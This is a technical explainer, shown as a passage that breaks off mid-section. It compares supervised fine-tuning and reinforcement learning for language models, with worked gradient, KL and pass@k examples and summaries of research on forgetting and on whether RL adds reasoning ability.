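# Which behaviours on-policy and offline fine-tuning reinforce in language models

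## Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and whose responses they train on

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers first pretrain the network on a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then fine-tune the base model by training it further on much less data, so that it answers questions, solves problems or responds in a certain style. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies responses, called demonstrations, and training makes them more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces the responses itself, some procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

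Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can both teach a model a new task, but they differ in which other behaviours they strengthen or weaken. Much of that difference depends on who wrote the responses they train on. Throughout, "initial model" means the model before the fine-tuning under discussion, whether or not it has had other training after pretraining.

### From token probabilities to a training step

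The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_{<t}$ the part of the response before position $t$, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. In RL, a model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt is called a *policy*. If a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 in turn, the response has probability 0.36. Long responses have tiny probabilities even when every token is likely. For example, a response of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has probability of about 0.007. Training code therefore works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

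An SFT step updates the parameters to increase $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the log-probability of the demonstration $y$ given the prompt $x$. The model generates no text during SFT. At each position it receives the demonstration's preceding tokens, regardless of what it would have written itself, and the update raises the probability of the demonstration's next token at the expense of the alternatives. Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the loss is the same as in pretraining, except that the prompt's tokens don't count towards it, so the model learns to answer users rather than predict what they will write.

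An RL step starts with generation. The model samples one or more responses to a prompt, and a scorer attaches a reward to each: a program that checks the final answer, say, or a second model trained on human preferences. Subtracting a baseline from the reward gives the *advantage*, $A$. The baseline is often the average reward of other responses to the same prompt, so the advantage measures how much better a response did than the model's usual attempt. The parameters then move according to

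$$\Delta\theta \propto A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely. A positive advantage pushes the response up and a negative one pushes it down.

This becomes the SFT update when $A$ is 1 and $y$ comes from a source other than the model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares the two losses and identifies the same two differences: where the responses come from, and whether some of them carry a negative weight. The first difference matters a lot because a response that the model never samples never enters the RL update.

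The most common RL method in this literature is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage, including tokens in the sensible steps of a wrong solution. If all four responses are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

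### Who wrote it, when, and whether it was any good

The labels "on-policy" and "offline" often appear as if they were opposites. They answer separate questions.

*On-policy* training uses responses sampled from the current state of the model in training, while *off-policy* training uses responses from any other source, such as a person, another model, or an earlier state of the same model. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this as its main distinction because it determines which partial responses the model trains on. Off-policy data can include steps the model would not reliably reach by itself. On-policy data includes the model's own mistakes, even those it makes only after an earlier small error.

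*Offline* training uses data fixed before training began, and *online* training keeps collecting more. An offline dataset can be on-policy for the first step at most, because after that step the model is no longer the one that wrote it. Online data can also be far off-policy, for instance when a larger model keeps writing new demonstrations while the smaller one trains. Lambert points out that most standard RL algorithms are derived as on-policy methods but are slightly off-policy in practice, since they take several update steps on one batch of samples, or generate text on machines whose copy of the model lags behind. GRPO compensates with a ratio of the response's current probability to its probability at sampling time, and clips that ratio to limit how far stale samples can move the model.

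Methods also differ in whether they learn from bad responses. In plain SFT the developer discards them, while GRPO makes them less likely. This distinction doesn't match the others either, and Shenfeld and colleagues use the mismatch in their experiments. One of their methods, 1–0 Reinforce, samples from the current model and gives correct responses a weight of 1 and incorrect ones a weight of 0, so it is SFT on the model's fresh correct answers. Another, SimPO, trains on fixed data but contrasts good responses with bad ones. Their grid does combine who wrote the responses and when they were written into a single axis, from "offline" to "on-policy", and they acknowledge that they did not study methods that are online but off-policy.

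The table places six common methods. An epoch is one pass through the training prompts.

| Method | Who writes the responses | On- or off-policy | Offline or online | What happens to bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on another model's outputs | Another model, usually a larger one | Off-policy | Offline | The developer discards them |
| Self-SFT | The initial model, once | Off-policy after the first step | Offline | The developer discards them |
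| SFT on data resampled every epoch | The model as it stood when the epoch began | Approximately on-policy | Online, in large batches | The developer discards them |
| Preference training on fixed pairs | Usually other models | Off-policy | Offline | Training lowers them relative to the better response in the pair |
| On-policy distillation | The model in training | On-policy | Online | No verdict on the whole response; tokens that the teacher model finds less likely go down |
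| GRPO | The model in training | On-policy, with a small lag | Online | Training lowers them |

The first two rows, SFT and self-SFT, differ mainly in whose responses they train on. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested both. For SFT they used responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model much larger than any they trained, and for self-SFT they used the initial model's own. In both cases they kept only responses that the reward function marked correct, so any difference in the results comes from how those responses were written or from which problems had a correct answer. Lambert describes self-SFT under its older name, rejection sampling, in which developers typically draw 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt and keep the ones a reward model scores highest.

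Preference training usually uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Lambert notes that both log-probabilities often fall, but the rejected response's falls further. Neither response has to come from the model being trained. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models, were trained on preferred responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model.

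### Measuring how far a model has moved

To compare a model before and after training one needs a number for the difference between two probability distributions. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when the distributions agree and grows as they part. Take a prompt with only two possible responses, a and b. The initial model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and after training they stand at 0.5 each. With natural logarithms,

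$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{initial} \,\|\, \text{trained}) = 0.9 \ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

while the same sum with the two models swapped comes to about 0.51. The order matters because the first distribution supplies the weights. Suppose training had gone the other way, to 0.99 and 0.01. Then KL(initial ‖ trained) would be about 0.14 and KL(trained ‖ initial) about 0.07. Putting the initial model first makes the measure more sensitive to behaviours that training removed; putting the trained model first makes it more sensitive to behaviours that used to be rare. For real models nobody can sum over every response, so researchers sample from $P$ and average $\log P(y) - \log Q(y)$.

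The order also determines the names "forward KL" and "reverse KL", but authors use "forward KL" for two different quantities. Shenfeld and colleagues use it for KL(initial ‖ trained), measured on prompts from the new task, which measures how far the trained model is from where it started. Chen and colleagues use it for KL(target ‖ trained), where the target is the distribution that the demonstrations come from. SFT minimises this second quantity, because the SFT loss equals it plus the target's entropy, which training cannot change.

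A single SFT run can lower the forward KL to the target while raising the forward KL from the initial model. Suppose every demonstration is response b, and SFT raises the model's probability of b from 0.1 to 0.5. The forward KL to the target falls from $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, while the forward KL from the initial model rises from 0 to 0.37. "SFT minimises forward KL" and "SFT produces a large forward KL" can therefore both be true of the same model, because the first refers to the target and the second to the initial model.

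Chen and colleagues give RL a matching description. Many RL runs subtract a penalty from the reward, $\beta$ times the KL of the trained model from the initial one. Maximising reward minus penalty is then the same as minimising the reverse KL, KL(trained ‖ target), for the target

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial model, $r$ the reward and $Z$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the two-response example, if b earns a reward of 1, a earns nothing and $\beta$ is 0.5, the target gives b a probability of about 0.45. So "target" does double duty as well. In SFT it belongs to whoever wrote the demonstrations and can lie anywhere, whereas in RL it is the initial model with its better responses scaled up. The derivation also needs $\beta$ to be above zero. Shenfeld and colleagues trained without any such penalty,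 so the equivalence doesn't apply to their runs as it stands.

### What the model can solve, and what it loses

The standard score for a problem-solving model is pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed. It is the $k = 1$ case of *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts will probably fail on one try, but has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Researchers therefore use pass@k at large $k$ to estimate *coverage*, the set of problems that a model can solve at all.

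Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large k. For example, suppose a model solves the two problems on a test in 20% and 2% of its attempts, so that pass@1 is 11% and pass@256 is nearly 100%. If training then raises the first rate to 90% and drops the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%. A rise in pass@1 without a rise in coverage is called *sharpening*, and this example is a severe case because coverage shrinks.

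Coverage doesn't reliably predict how a model will respond to further training. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several SFT objectives by their scores before and after RL, and the ranking by pass@k at large $k$ sometimes changes. In one case, on a small Qwen base model, the objective with the best scores before RL produced the worst model after it.

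*Forgetting* is a fall in performance on tasks outside the fine-tuning data. Chen and colleagues compute it as the average drop in accuracy over $M$ such tasks:

$$\Delta_d = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \left[ \mathcal{A}(\pi_0, \mathcal{T}'_j) - \mathcal{A}(\pi_T, \mathcal{T}'_j) \right]$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is accuracy, $\pi_T$ the trained model and $\mathcal{T}'_j$ the $j$-th other task. They train on one of three tasks (following instructions, general knowledge, an arithmetic game) and test on the remaining two, on competition mathematics and on two sets of safety prompts. An average like this can hide a good deal. If accuracy falls by 10 points on one task, stays level on a second and rises by 4 on a third, the reported drop is 2 points. The figure also depends on which tasks the researcher thought to include, and it means little without the gain on the target task beside it, because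 a model that has learned nothing has usually forgotten nothing. Shenfeld and colleagues deal with that last problem by training dozens of models per method under different settings, and comparing the best trade-off between learning and forgetting that each method reaches.

### Two disputes

Researchers disagree about whether RL can establish behaviours that the initial model did not show, or only makes existing ones more frequent. The question is difficult partly because a language model gives almost every string of text some probability above zero, so "did not show" needs a definition. Zhao and colleagues say that training *expands* the model's effective support if behaviours cross a threshold from negligible to non-negligible probability, and *reshapes* it if probability only moves among behaviours already above the threshold. They think RL mostly reshapes support but can expand it under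 strong exploration or guidance. Whether a given experiment shows expansion will depend on where the threshold is set. For example, a strategy that the model uses once in 10,000 attempts has about a 2.5% chance of appearing in 256 samples and is almost certain to appear in 100,000.

The other disagreement is over why RL often forgets less than SFT. Chen and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues both observe this gap and attribute it to on-policy data. Lai and colleagues, whose work Shenfeld and colleagues dispute, attribute it to RL making bad responses less likely. Much of the gap may also come from the particular demonstrations and training settings in these comparisons rather than from SFT itself. The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter change, is an obvious candidate. In Chen and colleagues' self-SFT runs, a smaller learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model then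 fell short on the target task even with more epochs.

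## How a response's probability sets the size of its update

Both disputes depend partly on how much one training step changes the model's tendency to give each possible response. For an idealised model, we can derive this in a few lines of algebra. The RL and SFT updates differ by one factor, which is the probability the model already gives to the response.

### The two gradients

RL tries to raise the expected reward. For a single prompt, which the formulas below leave out, the expected reward is

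$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)$$

When correct responses earn 1 and wrong ones 0, $J$ is the model's success rate. The rewards don't depend on the parameters, so only the probabilities contribute to the gradient, and the chain rule gives $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$. Therefore

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

This is the policy gradient. The sum runs over every possible string, but it is also an average over responses sampled from the model, so a developer can estimate it by sampling a few responses and averaging their $\nabla \log \pi$, each weighted by its reward. Williams published this algorithm in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, which gives the advantage, leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to one and so $\sum_y \pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \sum_y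 \pi = 0$.

SFT on a demonstration $y^*$ follows $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*)$ with a weight of 1, however likely the model is to produce $y^*$. In RL, a correct response that the model produces 500 times as often as another gets 500 times the weight on average. *From log π to π* (2026) summarises this contrast as SFT operating on log-probability and RL on probability.

One can also write the SFT gradient as an average over the model's own samples:

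$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, \frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gradient is a policy gradient with an implicit reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y^*)$ for the demonstration $y^*$ and zero for every other response. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives this result, and *GFT* (2026) repeats the derivation. A demonstration with probability 0.5 gets a reward of 2, and one with probability 0.001 gets a reward of 1,000.

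Wu and colleagues argue that the inverse weight makes gradients too large for unlikely demonstrations, and they propose a loss that removes it. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, describe the problem as unbounded variance; the worry is that training becomes erratic when the model gives a demonstration a very low probability. But the variance is unbounded only if training samples from the model until it produces the demonstration by chance, which Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, describe as a valid but impractical way to do SFT. Real SFT reads the demonstration from a file, so the rarity of the response and the size of its weight cancel exactly.

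A network outputs a raw score, or logit, for each token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the update that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes at each position: the demonstrated token's logit goes up by one minus its probability, and every other token's logit goes down by its own probability. These changes are multiplied by the learning rate, and before that none is larger than 1. SFT raises the logit of a demonstrated token by 0.1 if its probability is 0.9, and by 0.99 if its probability is 0.01. As Li and colleagues point out, the unlikely token may teach the model something new, or it may just be a different wording from an equally good one that the model preferred. SFT raises its logit by the same amount in either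 case.

### Four possible responses

Suppose a model has only four possible responses to a prompt, each with its own logit. A, B and D are correct and C is wrong. The success rate is 0.50 + 0.05 + 0.001 = 0.551. Raising the log-probability of one response pushes its logit up by one minus its probability and the others down by their probabilities, as with tokens. Averaging this over the model's samples, each weighted by its reward, gives an expected RL push on response $i$ of

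$$p_i\,(r_i - J)$$

The last column of the table shows an SFT step with D as the demonstration.

| Response | Correct? | Probability | Expected RL push on the logit | SFT push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.50 | +0.2245 | −0.500 |
| B | Yes | 0.05 | +0.0225 | −0.050 |
| C | No | 0.449 | −0.2474 | −0.449 |
| D | Yes | 0.001 | +0.0004 | +0.999 |

The three correct responses have the same advantage, 0.449, but A's logit rises 500 times as much as D's. SFT raises D's logit about 2,200 times as much as RL does.

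D's probability falls in a small RL step, even though D is correct and its logit rises. A response gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average across all responses. D's logit rises by less than this average, which is about +0.0023 here, while B's rises by more.

SFT on D pushes A's logit down harder than C's because A is more likely, regardless of whether A is correct. For a small step, A's probability falls, C's rises very slightly, and the success rate drops by about 0.0018 times the step size. Enough further steps would reverse the drop, since D is correct and would end up with nearly all the probability.

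These two oddities are equivalent, because a small RL step changes D's log-probability in proportion to the dot product of $\nabla J$ and $\nabla \log p_D$, and a small SFT step on D changes the success rate in proportion to the same dot product. Whenever RL makes a correct response rarer in expectation, SFT on that response would at first make the model less accurate.

The updates described so far are RL's average updates. A real RL step uses a small number of samples, and D has a 1.6% chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples and a 64% chance in 1,024. With REINFORCE on 16 samples, D's logit falls by about 0.0006 in a typical batch without D and rises by about 0.06 in the rare batch that contains it once. Averaged over many batches, these frequent small decreases and rare large increases produce a tiny increase.

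The table shows only the direct effect of an update, in a simplified model with a separate logit for each response. A real model's responses share tokens and parameters, so training on A may well raise D's probability too if D has many steps in common with A.

### When the model writes its own demonstrations

The inverse weight disappears in self-SFT, where the demonstrations are the model's own correct samples. Response $y$ enters the first step with frequency $\pi(y)\,r(y)$ and contributes $\nabla \log \pi(y)$, so the expected first update is the policy gradient from above, as in REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that self-SFT and REINFORCE with these rewards have identical update directions, and Davis and Recht reach the same result.

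Corrêa and colleagues also tried it in practice by repeatedly fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own verified solutions to planning puzzles. After five rounds, the number of solved tasks had risen by 196% in two of the three puzzle domains and by 401% in the third. Their procedure departs slightly from the theorem about fresh samples. They reused solutions from earlier rounds, and they kept only the shortest plan for each task, so the implicit reward favoured short plans as well as valid ones.

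The equivalence also depends on which samples are counted in the average. REINFORCE averages over all of them, with wrong ones contributing zero, while SFT on filtered data usually averages over only the correct ones. Davis and Recht show that averaging over only the correct samples follows the gradient of $\log J$, which is $\nabla J / J$, where $J$ is the model's success rate on the prompt. For a single prompt, the direction of the update is the same. Across prompts, the difference matters a lot, because a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time gets 100 times the weight it has under REINFORCE.

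### Prompts that give no gradient

For 0/1 rewards, the policy gradient can be split into what correct and wrong responses contribute:

$$\nabla_\theta J = J(1-J)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \mid \text{wrong}]\Big)$$

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, point out that the model's success rate on a prompt, $J$, affects the size of the update in two ways. It determines how often the model encounters a correct response ($J$) and how large that response's advantage is ($1-J$). The product $J(1-J)$ is 0.25 for a prompt that the model solves half the time, about 0.01 for one that it solves 1% or 99% of the time, and zero for one that it never or always solves. Wen and colleagues describe SFT as setting the chance of encountering a correct response to 1, so it can teach the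 model about a prompt that it never solves.

Equal rewards make every advantage zero, whether the responses are all excellent or all terrible. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a version of this for rewards of any kind:

$$\|\nabla_\theta J\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's responses to the prompt, $L$ is the response length, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the logits change with the parameters. If the model's responses are all bad and earn nearly equal rewards, the gradient is almost zero, even when the model could improve a lot.

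Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets had many prompts where the reward was low and barely varied, and RL did little for those prompts. Raising the learning rate, sampling more randomly or adding a bonus for varied output didn't solve the problem. A short SFT phase before RL worked much better. On some datasets, SFT on only 1% of the prompts let RL reach 96% of the reward it reached after SFT on all of them. These models are tiny by current standards, but the theorem holds for a model of any size.

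Davis and Recht conclude that if neither the model nor the developer can produce a correct answer, no refinement of the policy gradient will help.

### What GRPO's normalisation changes

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one response in a group of 16 is correct, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The correct response gets a weight of +3.87 and each wrong one gets −0.26. When half the group is correct, the weights are +1 and −1. So a correct response to a hard prompt gets nearly four times the weight of a correct response to a prompt the model answers correctly half the time.

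Davis and Recht show that, with very large groups, GRPO multiplies the policy gradient for a prompt by $1/\sqrt{J(1-J)}$, which is equivalent to maximising $2\arcsin\sqrt{J}$ instead of $J$. The table compares the multipliers. The row for groups of 16 uses their finite-group formula.

| Method | Solved 1% of the time | Solved 50% of the time | Solved 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
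| Averaging over correct samples only | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 3.7 |

Small groups weaken the effect because no response in a group of 16 can get a weight above 3.87. If the model solves a prompt 1% of the time, 85% of groups of that size contain no correct response and so produce no update. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these rescalings to plain $J$, and expect the best choice to depend on the task.

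All of this applies to whole prompts. Every correct response in a group gets the same weight, so GRPO doesn't favour a rare correct response over a common one. If D appears in a group of 16 with nine correct responses, it gets a weight of +0.88, as does every copy of A. If D were the only correct response in the group, it would get +3.87, because the model solved the prompt less often and not because D is rare.

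Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, make this precise. A correct response's expected contribution to GRPO's update is proportional to its current probability. For two correct responses, A and B, they derive an expected change in the log of the ratio between them of

$$\eta\, A^{+} K\, \big(\pi(\mathrm{A}) - \pi(\mathrm{B})\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $K$ the group size and $A^+$ the advantage that correct responses share. This is positive whenever A is the more likely one, and it grows as the gap grows. In their test with a small softmax policy and three correct outputs, the log-ratio widened as predicted, until the output that had started ahead held most of the probability. The reward is indifferent to this. Any mixture of correct responses earns the maximum, so the split between them depends on the path that training took.

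### Keeping the ratios or widening them

One could instead keep the initial model's correct responses in their original proportions and remove the wrong ones. This is conditioning on correctness:

$$\pi_+(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, r(y)}{J_0}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial model and $J_0$ its success rate. If the developer runs self-SFT on a very large set of samples until the model fits them, $\pi_+$ is what the model ends up with. Following the expected policy gradient in small steps leads somewhere else:

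| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.449 | 0.001 |
| Conditioning on correctness | 0.907 | 0.091 | 0 | 0.0018 |
| Policy gradient, at 99% success | 0.978 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0002 |

Conditioning keeps the ratio of A's probability to B's at 10 to 1 and nearly doubles D's probability. Gradient ascent widens the ratio to about 82 to 1 and cuts D's probability by almost four fifths. B's probability rises at first, then falls as A gains most of the probability. Both models give correct answers almost every time, so their pass@1 scores would be nearly the same.

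Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exact conditioning never lowers the success rate. When each response is a single choice, the relative improvement equals the variance of the success probability across responses, divided by the square of its mean. In the four-response example that is $(1-J)/J \approx 0.81$, just enough to raise the success rate from 0.551 to 1. Improvement is much slower when responses differ only slightly in how often they succeed. In Russo's example, a model starts by choosing evenly between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. One round of conditioning raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which closes 1% of the gap to the best policy. Repeated conditioning eventually closes this gap, and *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) proves convergence to an optimal policy for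 a broad class of decision problems.

Conditioning also limits how much a rare response can gain, because no response's probability can grow by more than a factor of $1/J_0$ in one round, which is 1.8 in the example. But on a prompt where D was the only correct response, the same rule would raise D's probability from 0.001 to 1. Among all distributions that give only correct responses, $\pi_+$ has the smallest KL from the initial model, a fact that Shenfeld and colleagues use in their account of forgetting.

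### How many steps per batch

Self-SFT begins as a policy gradient and ends at conditioning, so the number of steps between samplings must matter. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, study this with an algorithm they call RE(S). A frozen copy of the model supplies the responses for $S$ gradient steps, each step weights its responses by reward, and then the current model replaces the copy. RE(1) is REINFORCE. After $s$ steps, the expected push on a response's logit is

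$$\pi_0(y)\, r(y) - J_0\, \pi_s(y)$$

with $\pi_0$ now standing for the frozen copy and $\pi_s$ for the model in training. At the first step the two are equal and this is the policy gradient, $p(r - J)$. Later the first term stays put while the second follows the model, and the push reaches zero only when $\pi_s$ equals $\pi_0 r / J_0$, which is the conditioned distribution. A small $S$ therefore gives gradient ascent and a large one approximates conditioning.

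In the four-response example with a learning rate of 1, the ratio of A to B nearly doubles over the first dozen or so steps, then falls back towards 10 to 1. D's probability takes far longer to catch up, needing many hundreds of steps from the same frozen copy, because its logit can't rise by more than 0.001 per step. These figures are for expected updates. If the developer reuses the same 16 responses instead of drawing new ones from the copy, and D isn't among them, extra steps only push D further down.

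GRPO also takes several steps per batch, but it corrects for stale samples, so the expected update is still the current model's policy gradient until clipping takes effect. Reusing samples moves a method towards conditioning only if the developer leaves out this correction, as in ordinary SFT on filtered samples.

Wang and colleagues also find a case where on-policy training is much slower. A model chooses among $K$ actions with different rewards and starts with a small probability $x$ of choosing the best one. RE(1), the on-policy method, takes at least on the order of $x^{-(K-1)}$ steps to get close to the optimum, while RE(S), with $S$ on the order of $1/x$, takes at most on the order of $x^{-1}\log(1/x)$. Ignoring constants, that is a million steps versus about 7,000 for three actions and $x = 0.001$. RE(1) first moves probability to the second-best action, because that raises the reward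 fastest. Meanwhile, the best action becomes so rare that its gradient almost vanishes. In one simulation, where the best action earned 1 and the second-best 0.7, RE(1) stalled for a long time 0.3 below the optimum, while RE(512) kept improving. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a toy softmax model, where the probability of a likely but suboptimal action can rise early in training and fall later.

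RE(1) does converge to the optimum, and for any fixed $S$ the gap eventually shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps. But the theory assumes exact expected gradients, a separate logit for every action, rewards above zero for all actions, and a single best action. A mathematics problem with 0/1 rewards breaks the last two assumptions, because wrong answers earn nothing and A, B and D tie for best. More steps per batch would then preserve D's share among the correct responses, but nothing would raise D's probability above A's. Wang and colleagues leave open which of their results carry over to real language models.

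## The view that RL only makes existing behaviours more frequent

Because RL rewards only responses that the model samples, many researchers conclude that it can only make existing behaviours more or less likely, and that earlier training sets the limit on what the model can solve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the fullest argument that RL only makes existing behaviours more frequent, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They contrast language models with game-playing systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which started from scratch and kept improving without any explicit ceiling. A language model has vastly more possible actions than a Go player, so if it started from scratch it would almost never produce a rewarded response. Pretraining makes RL workable by making sensible responses likely, but it also narrows the search. Almost every sample stays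 close to what the base model would write anyway, and one that strays far is probably nonsense, so it gets no reward and becomes even less likely.

### Where the pass@k curves cross

If RL taught a model to solve new problems, the trained model should stay ahead of its initial model however many attempts each gets. Yue and colleagues tested this on mathematics, programming and problems with diagrams. For mathematics, they used models that other groups had trained with RL from Llama-3.1-8B and from Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They drew 128 samples per problem on most mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on small competition sets such as AIME 2024, which has 30 problems.

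The trained models did better at small k, but the initial models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On part of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the initial model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the initial model didn't solve.

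Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. The table shows the results, in percentages, on 821 held-out problems from the same collection and on the MATH-500 test set.

| Model | Held-out pass@1 | Held-out pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
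| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in held-out pass@1 came in the first 150 steps. The loss of coverage is hard to see at that point, and most of it came later. In the same comparison, three other RL algorithms ended with coverage very slightly above the base model's 69.1% on the held-out problems. So the evidence here is stronger for the claim that RL fails to add coverage than for the claim that it always reduces it.

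A trained model's samples are less varied than the base model's, which alone could explain its lower score at large k. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes its choices more random, until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. Its score at large k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Sampling 32 responses per prompt during training instead of 8 also improved the score slightly but didn't close the gap.

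### Are the trained model's responses already there?

Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model could have written the trained model's responses. They measured this with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low when a model assigns a high probability to a text. On two AIME problems, the base model assigned the trained model's responses about the same perplexity as its own more likely responses.

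Two problems are a very small sample, and an average over tokens can hide a decisive step. A single token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token response by only about 1.4%.

RL's contribution seems to lie in a small number of tokens. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but substituted the RL-trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL, which had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered 35% of the gain.

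They also sampled from the base model's distribution raised to the fourth power, which sharpens it by favouring responses that were already likely. On MATH-500 this raised pass@1 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RL reached 84.4%. On AIME, sharpening did no better overall than always taking the most likely token. RL therefore does more than exaggerate the base model's preferences. This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view, because a token can be fairly likely under the base model without being the most likely.

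### Learning from a stronger model instead

Yue and colleagues found a different pattern for distillation, in which a model trains on another model's responses. They tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions from its much stronger R1 model. Its pass@k was well above the base model's at every k they tested. They conclude that distillation can introduce new reasoning patterns, and suggest that RL might achieve more if it started from a distilled model.

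The result is consistent with how the two updates differ, since SFT can train the student on solutions it hasn't produced. But the distilled and RL-trained models came from different groups that used different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SFT versus RL. R1 also learned to reason partly through RL, so if RL adds no reasoning patterns, R1's base model must already have had them.

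### One output format takes over

With most models, nobody outside the developer knows what the pretraining data contained, so it is hard to tell what RL amplified. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own small models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. They included three datasets of worked solutions with recognisable formats in the pretraining data. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written as code, in different styles, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary prose. They then applied RL, mostly with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, on GSM8K's school-level word problems.

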